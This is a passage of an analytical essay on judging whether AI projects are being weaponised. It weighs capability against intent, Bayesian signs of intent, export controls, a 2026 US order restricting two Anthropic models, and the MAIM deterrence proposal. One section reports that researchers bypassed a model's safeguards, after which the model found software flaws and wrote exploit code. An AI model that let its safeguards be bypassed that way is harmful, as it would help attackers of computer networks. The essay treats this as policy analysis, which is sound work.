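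AI used for cyberattacks or intelligence analysis may run on an ordinary computer, and in these cases the claim that civilian and military AI are inseparable is nearly right. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that intelligence agencies could often find the military sites that matter, but that some dangerous uses of AI may not need a site that is easy to detect.

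Civilian and military AI are also hard to separate partly because governments and companies choose to mix them, which they find cheaper. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) proposes that institutions commit to keeping civilian and military staff, models, infrastructure and funding apart. If a laboratory had made that commitment, outsiders would learn something from finding an army officer on its project team. They would learn much less at present, because armed forces increasingly rely on public models, commercial cloud computing and civilian researchers.

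### Eight signs of intent

When the model reveals little, observers can look at what people do with it. Each of the signs below also has an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Why it may point to a weapon | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| End user | An army or weapons laboratory receives the model | Armies need translation, payroll and medical software |
| Procurement | A buyer orders parts that suit a weapon, perhaps through an intermediary | The parts have civilian uses, and many ordinary firms buy through intermediaries |
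| Military data | The training data describe weapons or targets | Journalists, historians and defensive researchers collect the same material |
| Specialised tuning | Developers train the model for a step in weapons work | Safety testers do this to find out how dangerous a model could become |
| Integration with weapons | The model's output steers or aims something | The system may be purely defensive, or a demonstration that nobody plans to field |
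| Testing | A team tries the system on a military range or in battlefield conditions | Makers of rescue drones need to know how their products cope with smoke and jamming |
| Doctrine | Manuals and exercises assume that troops will have the system | Armies plan for weapons they never buy and for weapons an enemy might use |
| Unusual secrecy | A laboratory hides its work, staff or location | The owner fears theft, competitors or attack |

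Tuning data usually reveal more about a model's intended use than general training data do. A general dataset may contain much of the public internet, while a tuning dataset is smaller and chosen for a task. SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms and conflict, observes that data often reflect more intention as people structure and label them. For example, the boxes around radars in the Zhousidun dataset suggest that the finished model was meant to recognise radars, but they do not show who wanted it.

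Integration and testing are even stronger evidence of military intent, because few civilian projects have a reason to connect a model to a warhead. But they happen late in development, so an observer who waits for a flight test may have little time left before the weapon is ready.

Secrecy is usually weak evidence of military intent, and Vaynman and Volpe's theory helps explain why. The more widely a country uses a technology, the more unrelated secrets an inspection could expose, so even an innocent government has good reason to refuse one. A sudden increase in secrecy may be more informative. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading Western scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, correctly concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. The same inference would often fail today, because AI developers may stop publishing for other reasons.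 When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it cited competition and safety as reasons for withholding details of the model's size and training, which it had published for earlier models.

Most of these signs are also better evidence of military use in general than of a decision to build a particular weapon. If an army tunes a model on footage from its own drones, for example, that is nearly conclusive evidence of military use but almost no evidence that the country wants a biological weapon. An analyst should therefore decide whether she is trying to establish military use or a decision to build a particular weapon before she collects signs.

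### How much should two signs change an estimate?

Suppose an analyst studies 2,000 civilian AI projects and believes that 100 of them, or 5 per cent, secretly serve a weapons programme, while the other 1,900 are innocent. She learns that one project bought equipment through an intermediary. She estimates that 40 per cent of weapons projects do this, compared with 10 per cent of innocent ones. Buying through an intermediary is therefore four times as common among weapons projects, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 4.

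If her estimates are right, 40 weapons projects and 190 other projects show the sign, so the probability that this project is for a weapon is 40 out of 230, or about 17 per cent.

She then learns that the project's scientists have stopped publishing. She thinks this happens in 60 per cent of weapons projects and 30 per cent of innocent ones, a likelihood ratio of 2. Of the projects that had used an intermediary, 24 weapons projects and 57 innocent ones would also have stopped publishing. The probability that this is a weapons project rises to 24 out of 81, or about 30 per cent. The project is still probably innocent, and whether a 30 per cent probability justifies action is a separate question.

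This calculation assumes that the two signs are independent, meaning that within each group, projects that use intermediaries are no more or less likely than others to stop publishing. If the second piece of news were instead a newspaper article about the purchase, based on the same customs record the analyst had used, it would add no information, and the probability should stay at about 17 per cent. If she counted the record twice, she would nearly double her estimate.

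American intelligence agencies made a mistake of this kind before the invasion of Iraq. They believed that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories, largely because of about a hundred reports from one informant, code-named Curveball. His story was false, and the number of reports did not make it more reliable.

The analyst's starting estimate matters as much as the signs. If she had started at 1 per cent, the two independent signs would have raised her estimate only to about 7 per cent. A suspicious rival who started at 20 per cent would reach 67 per cent on the same evidence. Both could be reasoning correctly, and neither could persuade the other without discussing why their starting estimates differed so much.

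Likelihood ratios can also change over time. If AI spreads through the economy and 30 per cent of innocent projects buy equipment through intermediaries, the ratio for that sign falls from 4 to about 1.3, and the two signs together give a probability of only 12 per cent. High integration therefore makes the signs of intent less informative, as well as making inspections riskier.

Nobody has reliable likelihood ratios for AI because there are too few confirmed cases to calculate them. The figures above are invented, and an analyst who used real-looking numbers could easily mistake her guesses for measurements. The method is still useful because it makes her ask how often innocent projects show the same sign, which is easy to forget when a purchase looks suspicious.

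### China's military-civil fusion

China's policy of military-civil fusion shows how differently two governments can interpret the same signs. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015, and in 2017 he took charge of a new Communist Party commission to oversee it. The policy aims to get companies, universities and the armed forces to share technology, staff and facilities. China's 2017 national AI plan applies the policy to AI and calls for technology to move in both directions between civilian and military users.

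In 2020 the US State Department described military-civil fusion as an aggressive strategy to give China the most technologically advanced military in the world, partly by stealing foreign technology. American officials also point to China's 2017 intelligence law, which requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work. On this view, any Chinese AI company may become a military supplier, whatever its managers want.

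China's foreign ministry replies that combining military and civilian development is common worldwide, including in the United States. The Pentagon's AI contracts lend this some support, as does SpaceX, which is a military contractor and owns Grok. But American companies have had more freedom to refuse military work. In 2018 Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage after its employees protested, and a Chinese company seems very unlikely to do that in public.

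Independent research suggests that China's military-civil fusion policy is real but less complete than American officials have implied. Kania and Laskai (2021), in *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy*, argue that much of it was still an aspiration and that Chinese planners had partly modelled it on American practice. If every Chinese company already worked for the military, the government would have little need for a national campaign to bring them together.

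The same model can serve civilian and military purposes. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted Meta's open-weight Llama model for military use by tuning it on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Within days, Meta announced that American defence agencies could also use Llama. An outsider who examined only the original model would have learned nothing about either country's military use of it. The tuning data and some of the researchers' employer revealed the Chinese project's military purpose, and outsiders could see both only because the researchers had published their work.

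China's military-civil fusion policy gives an American analyst reason to start with a higher estimate that a Chinese AI company helps the army. The policy also makes military ties common among Chinese companies, including those with no role in a secret weapon, so any single tie is weaker evidence. An analyst who raises her starting estimate because of the policy and then treats each company's military ties as strong evidence counts the policy twice.

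Chinese officials have used the phrase "military-civil fusion" less often in recent years. They may be trying to conceal the policy, as an American might suspect, or they may equally have noticed how many foreign restrictions cited the phrase. The policy was never secret, so it is better evidence that China wants its military to benefit from civilian AI than that anyone has ordered a particular weapon.

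In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about a rival's AI, whether or not they are right. If American leaders wrongly concluded that a Chinese civilian laboratory was about to produce a decisive weapon, they might consider attacking it.

### How export controls stand in for intent

Customs officials deciding whether to let a company sell an AI system abroad can't directly know what the buyer intends. Export rules therefore have them consider evidence such as who the customer is, what the customer says it will do with the system, and why the developer built the system.

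End-use rules cover products that don't appear on any control list. SIPRI explains that these "catch-all" controls may apply to software or technology destined for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their delivery systems, or for military use in a country under a United Nations arms embargo. China is under no such embargo, so countries that go no further leave most military AI sales to China uncontrolled. The United States goes further, and in 2020 it extended its restrictions on military customers in China to organisations whose work is meant to support military uses, even if they don't belong to the armed forces.

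End-use rules depend heavily on what buyers say. The self-described procurement manager in Moscow who ordered magnetic sensors gave a biomedical purpose, and a seller who believed him would have had no reason to refuse. End-user lists avoid this problem by naming the customers, but they are hard to keep complete. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) examined 343 contracts from 2020 to supply the Chinese military with AI equipment. Only about 8 per cent of the 273 suppliers it identified were on American export-control or sanctions lists. If one of the others had tried to buy American technology, checking its name against those lists would not have alerted the seller.

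Another test concerns the product's history. Software may need a licence if it was "specially designed or modified" for the development, production or use of a controlled item, such as a missile. For technical information, the usual test is whether it is "required" for the item to reach the performance that makes it controlled. SIPRI suggests that training data and the finished model can help answer both questions. A model trained on a company's own images of missile seekers would probably meet both tests, while a basic learning algorithm with thousands of uses would usually fail the "required" test.

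The American definition of "specially designed" comes close to being a test of intent. Software can fall outside the definition if its developers made it for general purposes, with no particular product in mind, and have documents from the time to prove it. Most general-purpose AI models would easily qualify, because their developers built them for general use. The test depends on what the developer had in mind when making the model, so it can miss a customer who forms a military plan after buying it.

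The rules also generally exempt basic research and anything in the public domain. The Zhousidun pictures were on a public website, so a navy could probably have downloaded them without anyone breaking an export rule, even if the pictures were made for military use. The same exemption covers open-weight models. Even where a rule applies, SIPRI notes that officials struggle to detect software transfers because nothing physical crosses a border.

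An export violation is therefore limited evidence of a weapons plan. It may show that a seller ignored the rules or that a buyer lied. A lie about the end use is worth investigating, but a company may lie because it wants better chips for its video games and knows that an honest application would fail.

In October 2022 the United States partly stopped trying to judge intent and began restricting sales of advanced chips to China according to the chips' performance, whether the customer was civilian or military. Officials argued that military-civil fusion had made it too hard to tell which buyers would help the army. Hickey calls controls on computing power a coarse tool because they often reduce both civilian and military capacity. For example, a Chinese hospital that wanted the best chips to analyse scans faced the same limit as a weapons laboratory.

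## Should an assessment require both capability and intent?

An assessor can flag an actor for its capability alone, for its intent alone, only if she finds both, or if she finds either one. The American chip controls of 2022 rely mainly on capability. The four rules give the same result in obvious cases but different results in the cases that worry governments most.

### Four rules and four cases

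Four hypothetical actors differ in capability and intent. The first is a country with some of the world's best AI models, an open research culture and no plans for a weapon. The second has similar models and is keeping open the option of building a weapon. The third is a group that wants to kill large numbers of people but has only an old chatbot and a rented garage. The fourth is a state that has publicly announced a programme to build AI-guided missiles.

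| Rule | Open civilian AI power | Hedging state | Hostile group with weak tools | Declared military programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability alone | Flagged | Flagged | Cleared | Flagged |
| Intent alone | Cleared | Depends | Flagged | Flagged |
| Both together | Cleared | Depends | Cleared | Flagged |
| Either one | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |

Whether an assessor who requires both capability and intent would flag the hedging state depends on what counts as intent. If intent means a decision to build a weapon, the state has none, and she would clear it. If a decision to keep the option open is enough, she could flag it, but only with evidence of a motive that governments rarely admit. Researchers still disagree about Japan's motives after decades of study.

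Every rule flags the declared programme, but this is little help because the state has already announced it. A flag also doesn't mean that a programme is unlawful, since Ukraine's drone programme would be flagged too. An assessor who accepts either capability or intent as sufficient flags all four actors and learns nothing about which to examine first.

The American political scientist J. David Singer combined capability and intent in a formula in a 1958 article on disarmament. Greenhough's *The origin of threat assessment* quotes it as "Threat-Perception = Estimated Capability x Estimated Intent". Because Singer multiplied the factors, the perceived threat falls to zero if either one does. He proposed reducing capability by placing weapons in the custody of the United Nations, but this never happened. Greenhough points out that a change of intent ended the Soviet threat when the Soviet Union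 dissolved. Russia kept thousands of warheads, though, and Western governments now count them as a threat again.

The formula ranks cases instead of giving a yes or no. With invented scores from 0 to 1, it gives the following results for the four cases.

| Case | Estimated capability | Estimated intent | Perceived threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open civilian AI power | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| Hedging state | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.32 |
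| Hostile group with weak tools | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Declared military programme | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |

The hedging state now ranks second, which seems right. The hostile group ranks low, but its score would rise fivefold if it obtained a model that raised its capability to 0.5. This illustrates fairly well why developers worry about novices.

Multiplying capability by intent gives a reliable score only if both estimates are reliable, and analysts often derive one from the other. Before the invasion of Iraq, they inferred Saddam Hussein's capability from his intent, so the same evidence raised both estimates. The scores also describe a single moment. If the civilian power elected an aggressive government and its intent score rose to 0.5, the threat would increase tenfold with no change in its capability. The formula also leaves out how much harm a weapon could do, so a small chance of an epidemic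 can rank below a near-certain purchase of artillery.

### The arguments for capability and for intent

People who prefer to judge capability argue that intent is hard to prove and can change quickly. The United States supplied Iran's first research reactor in the 1960s, when the Shah was an ally, and the 1979 revolution put a hostile government in charge of it. An outsider who waits for proof of a decision to build a weapon also loses some of the time it takes to convert the capability, which may be only hours for a cyberattack. With AI, the owner's peaceful plans also offer no protection against a thief who copies the model and intends to misuse it.

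But an assessor who judged capability alone would have to accuse every advanced economy. Whitlark and Mehta's nuclear count gives a rough idea of how often those accusations would be wrong. Only ten of their forty-two states with the means to build the bomb did so, or about 24 per cent. The share is probably lower for civilian programmes alone, because some of the ten built their enrichment or plutonium plants to make weapons. It could be lower still for AI, since many more countries will have the means.

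Some writers make a more fundamental objection, that AI is part of a country's industrial base rather than a class of weapon. Michael Horowitz made an early version of this argument in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), where he compared AI with electricity and the combustion engine. Arms factories need electricity, but nobody asks whether a country's electricity supply has crossed a weapons threshold.

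This is a good reason not to call a country's general AI capability a weapon, but a weaker reason to ignore that capability, because governments have long controlled parts of the industrial base without calling them weapons. In the early 1980s, a Toshiba subsidiary and a Norwegian company broke the Western allies' export rules by selling the Soviet Union computer-controlled machine tools that American officials believed helped it make quieter submarine propellers. The allies restricted only machines precise enough to have military value, and only for certain buyers. They did this without banning machine tools in general or accusing Japan of arming itself.

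The case for requiring both capability and intent resembles an idea in criminal law. In England it is an offence to carry a tool for use in a burglary, but a locksmith may carry the same tool to work, so the police need evidence of both the tool and the purpose. However, the police can usually stop a suspect and search his bag, while a state that suspects a rival's laboratory has to judge from a distance.

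### The case against counting compute

Gupta and Reddie have made the most developed attempt to combine capability and intent for AI. They first argue against using computing power to measure danger, a practice they call the "LLM Mirage" after the large language models (LLMs) behind today's chatbots.

They trace the mistake to a real discovery by researchers at Baidu and later OpenAI that models improved fairly predictably as developers increased their size, data and computing power. In 2020 Ben Buchanan, then at Georgetown University, described data, algorithms and computing power as an "AI triad". He argued that computing power gave the United States the most leverage, because few companies make advanced chips and officials can stop shipments of them. Officials then went from treating chips as a bottleneck for research to treating them as a measure of how easily someone could make a weapon,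 which does not follow.

Gupta and Reddie think this had two bad effects. Officials missed small, specialised systems like Ukraine's drone software, and they burdened large models that nobody was likely to misuse. Policy also became easy to bargain over, since the rules never specified what harm they were supposed to prevent. In January 2025 the Commerce Department published a framework that sorted countries into tiers and capped how many advanced chips many of them could buy. Within four months it announced it would withdraw the framework, citing the burden on industry and diplomacy. That December the Trump administration allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue, and neither decision was based on evidence that the danger had changed.

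They also point out that Chinese companies trained strong models, including DeepSeek-R1, on chips that complied with American rules. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because DeepSeek used Nvidia's H800, a powerful chip designed to fall just inside the 2022 limits, which the United States tightened in 2023. The same result would be expected whether limits on chips are useless or the 2022 limits were badly placed.

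*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends compute thresholds more modestly, as a first filter for identifying which models regulators should examine more closely. Gupta and Reddie's view is compatible with this, since they accept that computing power matters and want officials to adjust the thresholds as test results come in. Their stronger point is that such a filter misses every small system that is dangerous at one task.

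### A definition joined by "or"

Gupta and Reddie propose to define AI weaponisation by effects. Their definition has four parts, each of which leaves some cases hard to place.

| Clause | How they explain it | A hard case |
|---|---|---|
| "Intentional employment or objective immediate capability" | Deliberate misuse counts, and so does dangerous performance, whatever the developer wanted | OpenAI's Terra, which can read invoices and carry out cyberattacks |
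| Physical, digital or psychological harm | Destruction, cyberattacks, and deepfakes or propaganda on a scale that could incite violence or disrupt public life | A government's AI-written election advertising |
| An asymmetric advantage in conflict | Anything that could plausibly change a war, including intelligence analysis and logistics | A commercial delivery planner that an army also uses |
| To "materially facilitate such effects" | Cutting the skill, time or resources an attacker needs | A ship detector that needs a few hundred pictures to find radars |

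They call this an "intent-and-capability" definition, but its first clause joins intentional use and capability with "or", so either is enough. An assessor who applied this either-one rule would flag the open civilian AI power as soon as one of its models could find and exploit unknown software flaws.

They have a good reason for the "or", because intent is, in their words, "difficult to prove and insufficient for prevention". But elsewhere they seem to require intent as well. They argue that the definition can exclude a large model in benign use when there are no credible misuse scenarios, and that an AI model becomes a weapon through intentional development, modification or deployment. Terra is already weaponised if capability is enough, but if intent is also required, it remains a bookkeeping tool until somebody attacks with it.

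Using two separate terms would remove most of the confusion between capability and intent. Assessors could call a model "weaponisable" if it meets the capability requirement, and "weaponised" if somebody has adapted or used it to cause harm. They could then report that a model is weaponisable without accusing anyone.

The intent requirement is also narrower than it appears, because "employment" means use. A ministry that has secretly ordered a laboratory to prepare a model for weapons work has not yet met the requirement. A hostile group may meet it by attempting an attack with an old chatbot, even if the chatbot doesn't help.

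The definition also excludes most latent capability. A crop-monitoring model that would need "substantial retraining or architectural modification" to find military targets does not qualify, while a system that needs only minor changes does. Gupta and Reddie draw this line to protect legitimate research, and some such line is necessary. But it is hard to say which side of the line the Zhousidun detector started on. It could not find a radar before training, and the work needed to train it would be trivial for a navy but perhaps not for a village cooperative. A hedging state could keep its models one round of training short of the line and do that training in a crisis.

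### What the law of armed conflict contributes

Gupta and Reddie take their focus on effects from the law of armed conflict. American law tends to define a weapon by how it works. A firearm, for example, is defined as a weapon that expels a projectile by means of an explosive. The law of armed conflict is instead concerned with what a "means or method of warfare" does to soldiers and civilians, so a virus or a piece of code can qualify as a weapon.

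Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to decide whether using it would break international law in some or all circumstances. Reviewers look at the weapon's foreseeable effects, including whether soldiers could direct it at military targets and spare civilians. The United States has not joined the protocol, but its Defense Department reviews new weapons under its own policy.

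The article supports judging AI by its effects, but it is little help in finding a hidden build-up. Each state reviews its own weapons, usually in private, and only once it is studying or acquiring something as a weapon, so a general model in civilian use triggers no review. The reviewers also assess whether a weapon is lawful rather than whether the state has one, so a legal guided missile would pass even though it would alarm neighbouring states.

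### Testing what a system can do

Gupta and Reddie want to apply their definition through tests of specific dangerous tasks. Each test would specify the data, measure of success, conditions and hardware. The hardware matters because the same task may be easy on a large cluster and impossible on a laptop.

For cyberattacks, testers would give a model flawed software in an isolated environment and measure how long it takes to find a flaw and how often its exploit works. For military uses, they might measure how well it recognises targets when sensors are degraded or an enemy is jamming them. For chemical and biological weapons, they would test its ability to do design work rather than its ability to answer factual questions. Gupta and Reddie criticise one benchmark, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, for measuring mostly knowledge. The laboratory trial with novices supports this criticism.

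The tests would run continuously. Chip makers would have to lend new hardware to evaluators before getting an export licence, and owners of large private datasets would submit a sample. Academics would then build the best systems they could from this hardware and data. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, would design the tests, and a secure government computing centre would host them. If mid-range chips turned out to be enough for automated hacking, the Commerce Department would have to change its thresholds at once.

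That last step could fail if a dangerous task needs only the chips found in gaming computers, because officials would then have to either restrict gaming computers or admit that export controls won't stop the task. The scheme also covers only companies that need American licences or obey American regulators, so a foreign navy would not submit its pictures. Gupta and Reddie add that developers could tune their systems to the tests, and that a central testing body could favour whoever has access to it.

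All of the proposed tests measure capability. Assessors would still have to judge intent, the other half of the definition, from the uncertain signs that analysts have always used.

### A build-up spread over many systems

Assessing one system at a time can also miss what several systems do together. A country might have a satellite-image model for farming, an autopilot for delivery drones, a route planner for supermarkets and a translation system for its telephone network. None is close to being a weapon. An army that connected them could find a target, fly to it, supply the unit that launched the drone and listen to the enemy's reaction.

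To use invented numbers, suppose an assessor flags any system that shortens a state's conversion time by at least 25 per cent. The state has four systems that each shorten it by 20 per cent, so she flags none of them. If the savings multiply, a 24-month project would take about 10 months (24 × 0.8⁴), a reduction of more than half. Real savings would probably overlap, and physical testing would still take as long as before, but the total could easily exceed what a test of any single system would reveal.

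Gupta and Reddie want evaluators to test combinations of data, algorithms and chips, which is better than testing each alone. But their definition still concerns "an artificial intelligence system", so the crop-monitoring model would fall outside it no matter how many other systems the state had. The IAEA avoids a similar problem by mapping the routes a country as a whole could take to a weapon. An AI assessor would need to do the same, and estimate how long the state would take to get a weapon using everything it has. That would mean judging the state's whole economy, which draws objections from people who see AI as an industrial base.

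### The response sets the standard of proof

The choice among the four rules is easier once the assessor knows what someone will do with her answer. She can make two kinds of mistake. If the government acts against an innocent actor, it causes a false-alarm cost, C_false. If it fails to act against a guilty one, it suffers the cost of a miss, C_miss. When p is the probability that the actor is building a weapon, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false and waiting has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Acting is the cheaper choice when

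p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

Only the ratio of the two costs matters. In the earlier example, an analyst who found two signs of a weapons project reached a probability of 30 per cent. The invented ratios below show how that same estimate can support one response and rule out another.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm to cost of a miss | Probability needed | Is 30 per cent enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
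| Inspection | 1 to 9 | 10 per cent | Yes |
| Refusing an export licence | 1 to 3 | 25 per cent | Yes, narrowly |
| Military force | 9 to 1 | 90 per cent | No |

At a probability of 30 per cent, forgoing the inspection has an expected loss of 0.3 × 9 = 2.7, compared with 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for carrying it out. Using force has an expected loss of 0.7 × 9 = 6.3, compared with 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 for waiting.

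The harm from a miss is low in the last row, even though the weapon is the same, because it should include only the harm that bombing would prevent and milder responses would not. If inspections and sanctions would probably stop the project anyway, bombing it would prevent little additional harm. Bombing in response to a false alarm, on the other hand, could kill innocent people and start a war.

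The rule can also narrow a disagreement. From the same two signs, a trusting analyst reached 7 per cent and a suspicious one 67 per cent. Under the rule, they would disagree about whether to inspect the project, but neither would support attacking it.

Capability and intent are then both evidence about p, and how much of each the assessor needs depends on the bar. The rough nuclear figure of 24 per cent would clear the bar for an inspection without any evidence of intent, but it is far below 90 per cent. For force, an assessor would in practice need direct evidence of a decision, because too many innocent states have the same capability.

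Governments can abuse the rule by choosing how much weight to give each kind of error. When a state attacks a rival over a false alarm, the harm falls mainly on the people it bombs, so it will set the bar too low unless it counts their losses too. It can also claim that a miss would be unbearable. Ron Suskind's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) describes Vice-President Dick Cheney arguing that if there was a 1 per cent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda to get a nuclear weapon, the United States had to treat it as a certainty. In the formula, a 1 per cent bar means that a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio may be right for questioning two scientists, but it is much harder to defend for invading a country, where a mistake also does great harm.

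### The restriction of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the American government applied a capability standard to a commercial product. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to deny both to all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

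The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that officials feared hostile actors could bypass the safeguards too. On 26 June they let Mythos 5 return to more than 100 American companies and agencies, and on 30 June they lifted the controls.

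The order relied on a law about users' purposes, but officials offered no public evidence of anyone's intent. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the Commerce Department cited a rule on military-intelligence uses by customers from certain countries, including Russia and China. But the order covered every foreign national, including Canadians in civilian jobs, and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

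It was also unclear whether the law applied to the models. Export rules can cover the "release" of technology to a foreigner inside the United States, but someone who types a question into Fable 5 sees only the answer, not the model's code or parameters. The department had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could argue that users can train a rival model on the answers, but Harvard Law Review doubts that this amounts to a release. A lawsuit filed on 23 June made a similar argument.

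The decision rule can be used to judge the order separately from its legality. A false alarm would be very harmful, because hundreds of millions of people used the product, including some who defend computer networks, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). How harmful a miss would be depends on how much harm the order prevented. Anthropic reports that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. An attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could have used one of those models instead.

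The formula can account for how much harm a response would prevent. If the response would prevent only a tenth of the harm, the assessor should count only a tenth of C_miss. A ratio of 1 to 9 then becomes 1 to 0.9, which raises the threshold from 10 per cent to about 53 per cent. By Anthropic's account, the order prevented less than a tenth of the harm.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion. Officials could not know on 12 June what two weeks of testing would show, and they had some reason to prefer a short pause to waiting, because they could reverse a pause. But they could first have asked for a narrower response, such as the new filter Anthropic trained. Anthropic says the filter blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also refuses more harmless requests. Outsiders also had reason to wonder about the government's motives. Bove reports that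 the Defense Department had already named Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use the models for surveillance or autonomous warfare.

Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop almost all new releases, because researchers can find narrow ways around any model's safeguards. This is the familiar objection to judging countries by capability alone, applied to companies. Anthropic called for a legal process with clear technical grounds, and did not object to government power as such.

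When the government lifted the controls, it still did not refer to anyone's intent. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as basing the decision on an evaluation of "diversion risks", the chance that a product reaches the wrong people. Anthropic and several partners have since proposed to score each method of bypassing safeguards by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how little skill it takes to use and how easily people can find it. None of these criteria depends on what an attacker wants, which is reasonable for a company deciding how fast to repair its own product. The first would have been useful on 12 June, because it measures what an attacker gains beyond the tools he already has.

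### Deterring AI projects by threatening to disable them

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a far more drastic response. It argues that a state close to building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, would threaten its rivals' survival, so they would sabotage the project before it succeeded. If every state expects this, none will try. The paper calls this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that helped to restrain the nuclear powers, and argues that it already describes relations between the leading AI states.

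The threats escalate in steps. A state begins by spying on developers. It may then secretly sabotage a rival's training runs, move on to open cyberattacks against data centres or their power supply, and eventually bomb the data centres. Wider conflict is the step after that. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to describe these steps to one another in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. They also propose building large data centres far from cities.

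*Superintelligence Strategy* treats intent and capability differently for different actors. It relies on deterrence to restrain the intent of major powers, and on chip and model controls to limit the capabilities of terrorists, whom threats may not deter. This division is sensible, but the paper's argument about major powers depends very little on intent. It holds that a rival's superintelligence endangers other states whether the rival controls it or loses control of it. Because even a government with entirely peaceful aims could lose control, the trigger for sabotaging a rival's project is close to capability alone.

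That makes it important to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, partly so that nobody attacks data centres that only run consumer services. But they expect a project to be disabled if any rival thinks it poses an unacceptable risk, which lets the most nervous state decide. If five rivals each had an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging a civilian project to be dangerous, the chance of at least one making that mistake would be about 23 per cent.

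Critics have concentrated on the comparison with nuclear weapons. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of the research organisation RAND questioned it in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). A nuclear power retaliates after an attack that everyone can see, whereas under MAIM a state has to strike first, based on an estimate of what its rival will soon be able to do. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) adds that states may overlook a dangerous project or mistake a harmless project for a dangerous one. Robert Jervis's *Deterrence and Perception* (1982) had already described the general difficulty, which is that deterrence can fail if the two sides disagree about how much damage a threat would do or how likely it is to be carried out. A government that believes its laboratory is doing medical research won't expect an attack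 on it, and so won't be deterred.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence does not require perfect information, since nuclear powers also lived with vague red lines. The original paper contends that spying on most AI companies is easy and that a single unknown flaw in a phone or a workplace messaging program would be enough. This answer is better than it may seem because stolen messages can reveal plans as well as technical progress, and so may give evidence of intent that counting chips would not.

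The reply works well for the mildest steps on the escalation ladder and poorly for the most severe. Spying on an innocent company does limited harm, so under the decision rule a modest suspicion can justify it. Bombing a data centre that also serves hospitals and banks requires near certainty, and Hendrycks and colleagues think such attacks are probably unnecessary. But leaders may believe that missing a real threat would end their country, and so set the threshold for attack near zero. If two rivals both reason this way, each has grounds to attack the other over a project that neither can prove is dangerous.

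### When may a state use force in self-defence?

International law sets a higher bar for force than the decision rule does. The United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against one another except when the Security Council authorises it or in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers accept that a state may also act just before an attack, usually citing the standard that the American diplomat Daniel Webster set out after British forces destroyed the steamer *Caroline* in 1837. The need for self-defence had to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The response must also be necessary and proportionate.

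To meet this standard, a state must show that an attack is close, as well as showing capability and intent. Even a 90 per cent probability that a rival is secretly building a weapon would not be enough, since the rival might keep the weapon for years and never use it. In 1981 Israel argued that it had bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in self-defence. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack.

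Some governments want a looser rule. President Bush's *National Security Strategy* of 2002 argued that states should adapt the idea of an imminent threat to the "capabilities and objectives" of their enemies, because terrorists and hostile states could attack without visible preparations. In 2025 the United States again invoked self-defence after striking Iran's enrichment sites. A United Nations panel had rejected the looser rule in 2004, accepting action against imminent attacks but saying that a state with good evidence of a more distant danger should take that evidence to the Security Council. In practice, though, a permanent member can veto any action against itself, and the two leading AI powers are both permanent members.

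The law is less settled for the lower steps of the MAIM ladder. No treaty generally bans spying, but sabotage is harder to excuse. The *Tallinn Manual* (2013), a study of how international law applies to cyberattacks, reports that its experts agreed Stuxnet was a use of force but disagreed about whether it was serious enough to count as an armed attack. A state may sometimes break its obligations to another state to stop an unlawful act. But training a large civilian model is not unlawful, so a rival that sabotaged the training run could not rely on that excuse.

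## Could monitoring detect a hidden build-up in time?

Monitoring helps against a hidden build-up only if other governments find out early enough to act. They need time to notice the work and time to respond, and the two together have to be shorter than the conversion time:

detection time + response time < conversion time

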